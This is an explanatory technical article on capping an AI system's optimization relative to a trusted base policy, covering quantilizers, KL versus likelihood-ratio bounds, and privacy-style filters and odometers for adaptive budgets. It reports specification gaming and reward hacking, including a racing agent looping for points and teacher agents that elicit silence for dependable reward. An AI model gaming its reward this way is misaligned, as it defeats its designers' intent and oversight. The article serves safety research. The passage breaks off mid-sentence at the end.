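# Adjusting an AI system's optimization budget in light of deployment evidence

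## What is an optimization budget, and what evidence could change it?

An optimization budget is a cap on how far an AI system may depart from a trusted way of acting while it searches for actions that score well. This trusted way of acting, called the base distribution, gives every available action a probability. It might describe what people do in the same situation, what an older, well-understood policy does, or what a language model writes before it is trained to earn a reward. The system itself acts on a different distribution, the optimized policy, which shifts probability towards high-scoring actions, and the budget limits the size of that shift.

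Such a cap is useful because the score is usually only a stand-in for what the designer wants. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a learning system that played the racing game Coastrunners and maximized its score by moving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly. A designer who can't write down everything that matters can still require a system to stay fairly close to how people play. A tighter cap reduces both how much the system can raise its score and how much it can exploit whatever the score leaves out.

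An operator who sets the cap before deployment has to guess how dangerous the base distribution is. Deployment then provides evidence, such as a year without an incident, one bad incident, or logs in which the system used little of the optimization it was allowed. Whether any of this evidence should change the cap depends on what the operator based the cap on.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

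The simplest design with an explicit budget is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks the actions in a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top-scoring tenth of the distribution. With q = 1, it simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer limited to actions the base distribution could have produced.

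Its safety property is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An action inside the top fraction gets its base probability divided by q, and an action outside gets zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which Carey proves is no more than its base probability divided by q.

The likelihood ratio of an action is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base. The bits of selection are the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio the budget allows, so a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Now take any harm at all, and think of it as the set of actions that would cause it. Its base harm rate, p, is the sum of the base probabilities of those actions. Under b bits of selection each term in the sum can grow by a factor of 2^b at most, and therefore so can the total:

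P(harm) ≤ 2^b × p

The argument doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful, and it works for any policy that respects the cap, whether or not the policy is a quantilizer. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove the same inequality for a different purpose in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Their base is a "safe" model that never had access to a given copyrighted work, and the harm is an output that substantially resembles that work. A model within k bits of the safe one can produce such an output at most 2^k times as often.

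To turn the inequality into a budget, the operator declares a tolerated harm, h, and solves for b:

b = log₂(h / p)

Suppose the base harm rate is 1 in a million and the tolerated harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Optimization may then multiply the risk by up to 1,000, which is a budget of about 10 bits and lets a quantilizer sample from the top 0.1% of base actions. If deployment evidence raises the estimated base harm rate to 1 in 100,000, the allowed factor drops to 100, which is about 6.6 bits, or the top 1%. An operator who stayed at 10 bits could then guarantee only a harm rate of at most about 1 in 100, which is ten times the declared limit. Each tenfold increase in the estimated base harm rate reduces the budget by about 3.3 bits, and each tenfold decrease raises it by the same amount.

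*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the obvious way to build a quantilizer, which is to draw many samples from a model of human actions and keep the best. The chosen action must be one of the samples, so N samples give at most log₂ N bits of optimization. Ten bits take about a thousand samples per decision, and twenty bits take about a million. The post concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more dangerous to the same extent that it makes it more powerful. A reader replied that this statistical trade-off probably matters less than the chance that the base distribution was never safe, and a good deal of theory supports that objection.

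Carey built three control tasks in which the score given to the system differed from the true score. Plain optimizers gamed the given score in all three, and quantilizers beat them each time. Compared with simple imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better on a hopping-robot task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on a car task and a pinball game. These quantilizers were approximate, trained on samples of demonstrations, and the 1/q guarantee applies only to exact ones.

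The first of two limits on the guarantee concerns averages. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, says that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the base. Carey shows that this holds only if there is a ceiling on how good the unscored effects of actions can be. Without one, rare disasters in the base may be offset on average by equally rare large benefits, and selection can remove the benefits and keep the disasters. The bound on the probability of a named harm still holds, because probabilities can't be negative and so can't cancel out.

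The other limit concerns repetition. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each decision has a harm rate of at most p under the base distribution, whatever came before it, then n decisions at b bits each carry a total risk of at most n × 2^b × p. But some harms take a sequence of steps, each of them ordinary. For those the ratios multiply, so ten decisions at one bit each can make a particular sequence 1,024 times more likely than under the base distribution. Capping each decision therefore doesn't cap the total, and someone has to track the bits used across decisions.

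### Why the measure of distance matters

A cap on the largest likelihood ratio is a strict requirement. The commonly used measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the actions the optimized policy takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that every cutting-edge language model of the time had gone through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that kept it near a purely predictive base model.

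One advantage of KL divergence is that any policy at finite divergence from the base gives no probability to actions the base gives none. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not where it went, lacks this property. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the score. Total variation distance is therefore about the worst regularizer to use when the goal is to avoid maximizing the score.

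But an average can hide a great deal. The usual unit for KL divergence is the nat, which uses natural logarithms, so that 10 nats correspond to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. To make an event with a base rate of 1 in a million happen for certain costs ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A policy with 10 nats to spend can't quite afford that. It can afford to make the event happen about three-quarters of the time. The general bound is a standard inequality, which appears in *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026), a set of lecture notes on systems of interacting particles. For small base rates and a cap of K nats it comes to:

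P(harm) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

With K = 10 and p = 0.000001, this is about 0.77. A likelihood-ratio cap of the same nominal size gives 22,000 × 0.000001, or 0.022. The ratio between the two figures grows as the harm gets rarer.

| Base harm rate | Highest P(harm), likelihood ratio capped at 10 nats | Bound on P(harm), KL divergence capped at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.022 | 0.77 |
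| 1 in a billion | 0.000022 | 0.52 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000000022 | 0.39 |

The figures in the KL column are close to the exact worst case. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give the equation for that worst case, and solving it for the first row gives about 0.76. They also show that for very rare events, the worst case under a KL cap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/p). Under stricter divergences it shrinks as a power of p; for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared departure of the ratio from one, it shrinks as the square root. Making the base a million times safer therefore reduces the worst case enormously under a likelihood-ratio cap but barely halves it under a KL cap. Solving the same equation for the cap shows that the operator would have to set a KL cap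 near 0.006 nats to guarantee the 1 in 1,000 of the worked example by that cap alone. A likelihood-ratio cap of 6.9 nats gives the same guarantee.

These are worst cases, and a given policy may be nowhere near them. Vyas and colleagues show that a KL cap does almost as well if the logarithm of the ratio rarely strays far from its average. The familiar exponential bound then holds in a slightly weaker form, with a small added term for the cases where the logarithm does stray. An operator could try to check this condition, although the cases that matter are by definition uncommon.

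Training with a KL penalty also differs a little from training under a KL cap, because the penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence but sets no maximum divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the standard derivation of the best policy under such a penalty: it multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no likelihood ratio can exceed e^10, so the penalty also imposes a likelihood-ratio cap of 10 nats. If rewards have no ceiling, no such cap follows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under KL regularization while being no more useful than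 the base. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is the benign case, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

A budget meant to contain rare harms should therefore cap the likelihood ratio. KL divergence is easier to train with, but a KL value alone gives very little information about a one-in-a-million event.

### Three quantities that evidence might change

For a system that makes many decisions under one total, the bits still available are

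log₂(h / p) − bits already spent

and deployment evidence might bear on any of the three quantities in that expression.

An operator can compute how much of the budget the system has used, without waiting for anything to go wrong, by logging the probabilities that the optimized policy and the base each assigned to every decision. A system that stayed close to its base for a month may have budget left over, and using the remainder later need not weaken the guarantee. When the size of each step depends on earlier results, simple addition can give a misleading total. Privacy filters, which are stopping rules from the study of data privacy, are designed to handle this case.

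The base harm rate, p, is also a matter of fact, but it is a fact about the world and much harder to determine. Incidents, tests and periods without incidents all provide some evidence about it, which Bayesian updating can combine. Outcomes under the optimized policy are indirect evidence, since selection has already changed the odds. The rate also varies with the situation. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that asks a model to print a text and includes the whole text. The safe model will reproduce it too, so the base rate for that prompt is close to one and even the tightest cap offers no protection. An operator who learns that users are making new kinds of requests therefore learns something about p before any harm occurs.

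How much harm to tolerate is a choice, and no number of months without harm can show that 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. Evidence may well give people reasons to reconsider the limit, for instance if the system proves far more useful than they expected, but setting it would still be a choice. The people who bear the risk may have a view about who should make it.

Someone who looks only at the cap can't tell which of these changes was made. In the worked example, the budget starts at 10 bits. If the operator learns that the base harm rate, p, is really 1 in 10 million, the budget rises to 13.3 bits and the guarantee stays at 1 in 1,000. If the operator instead decides to accept a harm probability, h, of 1 in 100, the budget also rises to 13.3 bits, but the guarantee is ten times weaker. An operator who loosens the budget after a quiet year because "it has been going well" could be relying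 on a (possibly poor) estimate of p or raising h without saying so. The operator should therefore record which quantity changed and why.

### The dependence on a sound base

All of this takes the base distribution as given. In practice, people often trust the distribution of the human demonstrators, but the computer measures against a model trained to imitate them.

Cohen and colleagues studied what this substitution does to a KL limit. They first observe that a policy can be close to a good imitator without being close to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the measure used in training, the imitator is an excellent copy, only 0.001 nats away from the demonstrator. A policy that matches the imitator exactly uses none of its budget, yet its KL divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because it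 sometimes takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, there is a second one in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some event that has never yet happened, and from then on maximizes reward by whatever means. The second program is longer only by the Δ bits of code needed to describe the event and the maximizing. Both hypotheses fit the data so far equally well, because the event hasn't occurred, so the imitator has to give the second at least 2^−Δ of the weight of the first. Once the event occurs, an optimizer can switch permanently to pure maximization by using about Δ bits of its budget once. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, Δ is small, however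 scrupulous the demonstrators were.

More training data hardly helps. It only removes some of the simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A better measure of distance wouldn't help either. The imitator assigns every stretch of maximizing behaviour at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a maximizer assigns it, so a likelihood-ratio cap of Δ bits would also allow that behaviour.

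The bound of 2^b × p still holds, but the estimate of p can be wrong. If human records suggest a harm rate of 1 in a million while the imitator's own rate is 1 in 10,000, a 10-bit budget permits a harm rate of about 1 in 10. The correct p is the harm rate of the distribution from which the system measures its departures, so a new version of the imitator needs a new estimate.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and the simulated partner. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers fixed the total KL divergence over a whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the 20-nat agents learned to say nothing because that earned reward dependably. Most of their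 divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. The 10-nat agents did the same part of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it judged the base model the better teacher 89% of the time against the 20-nat agents and 85% of the time against the 10-nat ones. Longer conversations under the same total did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent, so the researchers advise measuring total divergence rather than divergence per word.

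They doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who answers "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agents were within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from the people it imitated. This evidence is only suggestive. The models were weak by present standards, the harm was a teacher being rude, and, as the paper states, the experiment supports parts of the argument but does not test the theorem itself. The conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), kept the conclusion.

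They propose a more cautious base as the remedy. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and hands control to a human with the remaining probability. If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, this base never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within budget of the base is also within budget of the demonstrator. The drawback is that the system sometimes stops and asks, though less and less often over time. When they wrote, nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator, and they were reluctant to endorse the obvious approximation, an ensemble of ordinary models, where a catastrophe is possible.

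Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, have since defended imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. This is compatible with the earlier result, because without further optimization an imitator takes strange actions about as rarely as it predicts a human would. The problem with the KL limit arose when an optimizer searched for those actions.

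## How can a total budget hold when each step's share is chosen along the way?

Some harms require a sequence of decisions, so an operator has to limit the total amount of optimization as well as the amount at each decision. This would be easy if the operator fixed each decision's share in advance, but few operators would want to do that. They would rather hold some budget back, allocate more to a hard task than to a routine one, or cut the next share after a worrying result. Each share then depends on what has already happened, which is partly due to chance.

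Data privacy researchers have faced the same problem, and they also work with likelihood ratios. Their results apply to optimization almost unchanged, but the most attractive one doesn't help every kind of optimizer.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. Anyone who already knows every record but one can work out the last record from the exact count. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise, and differential privacy is a standard for how much noise is enough. It compares two datasets that differ in one person's record, called neighbours, and requires that every published result be nearly as likely under one as under the other. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set of results G,

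P(A(x) ∈ G) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) ∈ G) + δ

*DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect as plausible deniability, meaning a person can deny having been in the data and the result will not prove otherwise.

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. One record changes the diabetes count by at most 1, so the hospital can achieve any ε by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (an exponential distribution mirrored around zero) with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10 patients, and changing one record can't make any published count more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely.

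Delta is an allowance for failure. A procedure that publishes the entire dataset one time in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10^-6.

The privacy loss of a result is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one dataset to its probability under the other. The definition holds if this loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. When δ = 0, ε caps the size of the log-likelihood ratio, in nats, so switching datasets can make no result more than e^ε times as likely or less than 1/e^ε times as likely.

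### Shares fixed in advance

Losses accumulate when the hospital answers many questions. The basic composition theorem adds up the epsilons and the deltas, so a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10, which allows a ratio of about 22,000. This bound is very pessimistic, because the loss would only get that high if all hundred results pointed the same way.

The worst procedure with a given ε is a biased coin known as randomized response. It reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, and otherwise reports the opposite. A true report adds 0.1 to the privacy loss and a false one subtracts 0.1. Over a hundred tosses most of this cancels, leaving an average loss of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of the cancellation. If each step has its own εᵢ and no δ, the total is

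ε = √(2 ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + Σεᵢ(e^εᵢ − 1)/(e^εᵢ + 1)

For small equal shares, this total grows with the square root of the number of steps. The hundred answers now come to about 5.8 at δ = 10^-6, which corresponds to a ratio of about 316.

Both theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and each question's share of the budget to be fixed before the first answer arrives. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that people had generally overlooked it. An analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer passes a threshold violates this requirement, because stopping early amounts to setting all later shares to zero.

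They therefore defined the privacy filter. Before each step, the analyst proposes a share, using anything learned so far. The filter takes the shares up to and including that one as input and outputs either "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, for every strategy the analyst might follow, the probability that the loss passes the limit ε while the output is still "continue" is at most δ.

A valid filter can add up the shares and halt if the next one would take the sum over the limit. Once the analyst has picked a share, the loss at that step can't exceed it, whatever the reason for the choice. The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the shares on every possible course of events. Because this bound holds for each course separately, the analyst can't exceed the limit by steering toward a particular one.

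The advanced formula relies on averages, and Rogers and colleagues showed that it can't be used in the same way as a running account of what the analyst has spent. It gives about 4.0 for fifty steps of 0.1 and about 5.8 for a hundred, and each figure has a small chance of being too low. An analyst who watches the losses can stop when the current figure is too low, and every further step is another chance for that to happen. With no limit on the number of steps, the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about random walks, implies that an analyst who keeps going with the biased coin is certain to reach such a step eventually.

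Rogers and colleagues built their proof around an analyst who does this. They found that the effect is slight when δ is very small. The figures in a privacy odometer, their term for a running account that stays valid at every step, must be somewhat larger than those from the advanced formula.

A filter is easier to construct because it only has to keep the loss under a single limit set in advance. Rogers and colleagues constructed one whose total grows at the same rate as in advanced composition, but with large constants. For a hundred steps of 0.1 at δ = 10^-6, it needs a limit of about 8.7, not much lower than the 10 given by simple addition.

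### A filter that costs almost nothing extra

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of that penalty. Their filter halts before

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ²

exceeds the limit ε, where the sums include the share of the step about to happen. The whole interaction is then (ε, δ)-differentially private, however the analyst chose the shares. (If the steps have deltas of their own, those add up separately and count towards the total δ.) For small shares this is practically the advanced composition formula, the same one that fails as a running account. It works here because the analyst fixes the limit before the first step.

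A hundred steps of 0.1 make Σεᵢ² equal to 1, so the total is about 5.8 at δ = 10^-6 and about 6.9 at δ = 10^-9. Under a limit of 10 with δ = 10^-6, the filter allows 270 such steps, while simple addition allows 100. Shares can be unequal, but large ones use up the budget disproportionately. One step of 0.5 adds as much to Σεᵢ² as 25 steps of 0.1, whereas under simple addition it counts as only five.

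The proof splits the privacy loss at each step into its average, given everything that has happened so far, and the deviation from that average. The average is at most ½εᵢ², which accounts for the second term of the formula. The deviations average zero whatever came before, so their running total, M, is a martingale, which behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can change the stake each round or stop playing, but neither makes the game profitable on average.

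To get from averages to probabilities, write V for Σεᵢ² and consider the quantity e^(λM − λ²V/2), where λ is any positive number fixed in advance. It starts at 1, it is never negative, and on average it never grows. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that such a quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. Taking logarithms, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that

M ≤ ln(1/δ)/λ + λV/2

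holds at every step at once. As V grows, the right-hand side traces a straight line. The term √(2 ln(1/δ) × V) in the filter traces a curve that lies below the line everywhere except at one point, where the two touch, and λ determines where that point is.

The fixed limit determines which value of V will trigger the halt, and the analyst uses that value to choose λ. With a limit of 5.76 and δ = 10^-6, the halt comes at V = 1 and the line is 2.63 + 2.63V. Earlier in the run the line is higher than the curve, but the total is still below 5.76, which is all the guarantee requires. Without a limit, the analyst doesn't know where the line should touch the curve. The same problem arises if an operator raises the limit halfway through because the run has gone well. The original proof covers any pattern of shares under the original limit, but not a change of limit.

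Whitehouse and colleagues call V "intrinsic time" because the shares determine how fast it passes. The filter doesn't help with short runs of small steps. At δ = 10^-6 and steps of 0.1, simple addition gives a lower total for the first thirty steps, and if every share is 2 nats or more, the filter never gives a lower total than addition. When the steps have no deltas of their own, an operator can apply both rules and halt only when both require it. When the operator halts, either the sum of the shares is within the limit, so the loss certainly is too, or V is still in the range that the line covers.

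The filter's bound is still somewhat loose. For the hundred steps at δ = 10^-6, it gives 5.8, while an exact calculation with fixed shares gives about 4.8. Exact calculations track the entire distribution of the privacy loss at each step instead of a single number. Two groups independently showed that, in general, it is not valid to apply this method to realized shares and halt when the exact total would cross a limit fixed in advance.

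Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, explain the failure with two rounds. The analyst makes one query, looks at the answer, and picks one of two follow-up queries. Either follow-up would fit within the budget if the analyst had chosen it beforehand. But one may be worse for frequent small privacy losses and the other for rare large ones. If the analyst chooses between them based on the first answer, the resulting combination can be worse than both planned sequences and exceed the budget. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, found a counterexample of this kind among subsampled Gaussian mechanisms, the standard tool for training machine-learning models privately.

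Single numbers don't have this problem, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. Regehr and colleagues also show that, for the symmetric queries usual in practice, the exact filter exceeds its stated parameters by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. This matters for optimization because an operator who logs every action probability can do exact accounting and may well want to. A single-number total is looser, but its guarantee holds even when each step's share is chosen adaptively.

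### From two datasets to two policies

Nothing in these proofs depends on the two distributions coming from datasets. Regehr and colleagues, for instance, fix an arbitrary pair at the outset. So let the optimized policy and the base policy each act in the same environment, and compare the probabilities they give to one complete run of situations and actions:

P(run, optimized) = product over steps of P(situation | past) × P_opt(action | past)

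P(run, base) = product over steps of P(situation | past) × P_base(action | past)

The environment's factors are the same in both lines, so dividing one line by the other cancels them and leaves the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the number of nats used over a whole run is the sum of the nats used at each step. Computing it doesn't require a model of the environment.

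Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, use the same cancellation for privacy, and there the factors that cancel are the analyst's requests. For a deployed AI system, the environment takes the analyst's place in the proof. A valid filter must hold for every strategy an analyst could follow, so the result also covers users who deliberately try to mislead the system.

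The total budget holds only if the environment responds to what the system does, and not to the fact that it is the optimized system. If staff supervise the optimized system less closely because they trust it more, the environment's factors differ between the optimized system and the base policy, so they don't cancel. The operator can correct for this by estimating how often the base policy would cause harm under the same light supervision.

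Parts of this translation have already been published. *SPoRt* (2025), a paper on certifying policies learned by reinforcement learning, proves the version with simple addition, in which a trajectory's probability under the new policy is at most its probability under the base policy times the product of the ceilings on the step ratios. *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a lemma, described there as "in substance, the advanced composition theorem", that applies to two probability laws for one sequential experiment. The lemma's constants are looser, giving about 9.3 nats instead of 5.8 for a hundred decisions of 0.1 each at δ = 10^-6.

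That lemma uses one fixed ceiling for every decision. To let the ceilings depend on the run, one can replace the two datasets in Whitehouse and colleagues' argument with the two policies. The gambler's stake becomes the share of the budget that the operator, or the system itself, assigns to the next decision before drawing the action. This last step is derived from the published results and does not appear as a theorem in any of these papers.

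A bound on harm follows from a short argument that Taylor and colleagues use for privacy. Divide all possible runs into those whose total log ratio stays within ε and those where it doesn't. Harmful runs within the limit are at most e^ε times as likely as under the base. The runs outside it have a combined probability of at most δ under the optimized policy. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ e^ε × p + δ

Here p is the probability that the base policy would cause the harm at some point during the whole run, not in a single decision. If a deployment consists of 10,000 decisions, and each has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing the harm under the base policy, then p is at most 1 in a million.

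A system that is driving a car or running a ward's medication schedule can't halt the way a database can stop answering questions, but it can fall back to the base policy. From then on, every step ratio is exactly 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the total stops growing however long the run continues. This is equivalent to setting all later shares to zero in the privacy setting, so the guarantee also covers the steps after the fallback. Those steps are only as safe as the base policy, and p already includes their risk.

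### Delta is a probability of harm

In the privacy setting δ is a small chance that someone's secret gets out. In the bound above it is added directly to the probability of harm. The runs outside the limit might be perfectly harmless, but the theorem can't rule out that every one of them is a disaster. An operator who tolerates a harm probability of h has to choose δ below h, and then has

ε = ln((h − δ)/p)

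nats to spend over the whole run.

This example again uses a base harm rate of 1 in a million, this time for the whole run, and a tolerated harm of 1 in 1,000. The table shows the guarantee for a hundred decisions with shares of 0.1 nats, under several choices of δ.

| Accounting | Total, in nats | e^ε × p | Bound on P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10.0 | 0.0220 | 0.0220 |
| Filter, δ = 10^-3 | 4.2 | 0.00007 | 0.00107 |
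| Filter, δ = 10^-5 | 5.3 | 0.00020 | 0.00021 |
| Filter, δ = 10^-6 | 5.8 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |
| Filter, δ = 10^-9 | 6.9 | 0.00103 | 0.00103 |

Only the two middle choices of δ meet the limit. At 10^-3, the failure allowance alone uses up all the harm the operator tolerates. At 10^-9, the allowance is negligible, but the total has risen enough that the first term narrowly exceeds the limit. Privacy engineers usually set δ well below one over the number of records in the dataset, a convention unrelated to tolerated harm. An operator who copies a δ from privacy software could easily end up with one that is too large or too small to meet the limit.

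The filter's advantage over simple addition also shrinks as the harm gets rarer. With the allowed factor still at 1,000, δ set to a tenth of the tolerated harm, and each decision using 0.1 nats, simple addition permits 69 decisions however rare the harm is. The filter permits 186 if the tolerated harm is 1 in 1,000, 87 if it is 1 in a billion, and 69 if it is 1 in a trillion. Smaller steps restore the advantage. At 0.01 nats per decision and a tolerated harm of 1 in a trillion, the filter permits nearly 7,000 decisions and simple addition permits 690. So for the rarest harms, the filter mainly helps a system that departs from its base very slightly and very often.

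### Why a quantilizer pays the full price

The square-root saving depends on cancellation, which requires a cap in both directions. If no action becomes more than e^ε times as likely or less than 1/e^ε times as likely, the average loss per step is at most ½ε², or 0.005 nats for a share of ε = 0.1. If the cap limits only increases, the average loss can be as high as ε.

A quantilizer is the extreme case, where only simple addition of each step's share is valid. Apart from any action that straddles the cut-off, it only takes actions that it has made 1/q times as likely, so each decision adds log(1/q) to the total, and no later decision reduces it. With q = 0.905, which discards only the worst 9.5% of base actions, each decision adds 0.1 nats. After a hundred decisions the total is certain to be 10 nats, although the filter's formula would put the chance of passing 5.8 at no more than one in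 a million. A harm that occurs only if all hundred actions come from the top 90.5% would happen about once in 22,000 runs under the base, but in every run under the quantilizer.

A designer can restore the two-sided cap by mixing the quantilizer with its base. For example, the system could imitate the base in a random 90.5% of decisions and quantilize with q = 0.475 in the other 9.5%. Actions in the top 47.5% then become 1.105 times as likely as under the base, and all others 0.905 times as likely. The log ratio is always plus or minus 0.1, as with the biased coin, so the filter applies.

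The best policy under a KL penalty also qualifies if rewards at each decision lie between 0 and 1. With a penalty of β = 10 per nat, every log ratio stays within ±0.1. A trained model may not reach that policy, so an operator would still have to check the ratios.

Whether dilution is worthwhile depends on the length of the run. This comparison uses the worked example's budget of about 6.9 nats, with δ = 10^-6, and rates each action by its percentile among base actions, so the base averages 50. Over 100 decisions with equal shares, a plain quantilizer under simple addition averages 53.3 and a diluted one under the filter averages 52.9. Their averages are equal at about 130 decisions, and the diluted quantilizer does better in longer runs. Over 10,000 decisions, it averages 50.30 and the plain one averages 50.03.

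The filter makes a long run several times more productive, but ten bits spread over 10,000 decisions still improve each one very little. If a few decisions matter far more than the rest, the operator can do better by following the base until one of them comes up. Using the whole budget on that decision lets a quantilizer draw from the top 0.1% of base actions. Simply adding up the steps' shares allows this, even when the operator doesn't know in advance which decision it will be.

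## Can spending be tracked without a fixed total, and may the tracker look at outcomes?

A filter needs a limit fixed before the first step, but many deployments have no natural total because nobody knows how long they will last. A privacy odometer needs no limit. Given a failure probability δ, it outputs a figure for the total spent so far after every step. It is valid if, for any analyst strategy, the probability that the loss *ever* exceeds the current figure is at most δ.

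### The price of a figure that always holds

Adding up the shares gives a valid odometer. An odometer that takes advantage of cancellation has to give higher figures than the advanced formula, because an analyst can stop when the figure is too low. Rogers and colleagues worked out how much higher. Their analyst tosses the biased coin up to n times, where n is the number of records in the dataset, and the proof checks the loss at a few moments, each many times later than the one before. By each checkpoint the new tosses far outnumber the old ones, so the loss has a nearly independent chance, of about δ, of exceeding the advanced formula's figure. With roughly log n checkpoints, the overall chance is about δ × log n. Replacing ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(log n / δ) brings that chance back to δ, and no valid odometer can improve on the result by more than a constant factor.

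The figure grows by a factor of at most about √(log log n), where n is the number of records in the dataset, and usually by much less. With a million records, the increase is about 9% at δ = 10^-6 and 37% at δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. An AI deployment has no dataset, but n also sets the smallest amount of spending that the odometer tracks closely, and Rogers and colleagues note that any other small threshold would work.

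Whitehouse and colleagues later built three odometers with much better constants. Their filter odometer is the straight line from the proof of their filter, which touches the advanced formula at one chosen point and gets further from it on both sides. The mixture odometer averages over many values of λ instead of picking one, and the stitched odometer joins bounds for successive ranges of V, the sum of the squared shares. The table shows their bounds for shares of 0.1 nats with δ = 10^-6. The filter and mixture odometers are tuned to 100 decisions, and the stitched one starts at 10.

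| Decisions | Simple addition | Formula for one preset moment | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Stitched odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 103 | 315 | 110 | 112 |

At 100 decisions, the mixture odometer's bound is about 7% higher than a bound for a moment chosen in advance, and the stitched odometer's is 12% higher. The stitched bound grows most slowly in the very long run, although the mixture bound is still slightly lower at 10,000 decisions. Whitehouse and colleagues conjecture that little improvement is possible, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later. Only the simple addition column applies to a plain quantilizer, whose log ratios never cancel.

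*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) describes a cruder construction, in which the operator runs several filters side by side with different limits and reports the smallest limit that the spending hasn't yet passed. If the operator divides δ among the filters, the chance that any of them fails is still at most δ.

An odometer reading doesn't cap the probability of harm by itself. Dividing the runs as before shows that, for any figure u,

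P(harm, and the final reading is at most u) ≤ e^u × p + δ

so the operator still needs a highest acceptable reading to get a guarantee for the deployment as a whole. Suppose the base harm rate for the whole run is 1 in a million and the operator sets a limit of 5.8 nats, but would raise it to 8 if all went well. The reading stays valid after the change, which is more than the filter could offer. But the guarantee for this policy has to use 8 nats from the start, and that allows a harm probability of about 0.003, three times the 1 in 1,000 of the worked example. A deployment with no planned end has a further problem, since p covers the whole run and grows with its length.

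### Three levels of information

These filters and odometers use the shares that the operator assigned, but not the actions that the system then took. An operator with complete logs knows much more than that. How much the extra information is worth is the subject of work by Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*. They distinguish three levels:

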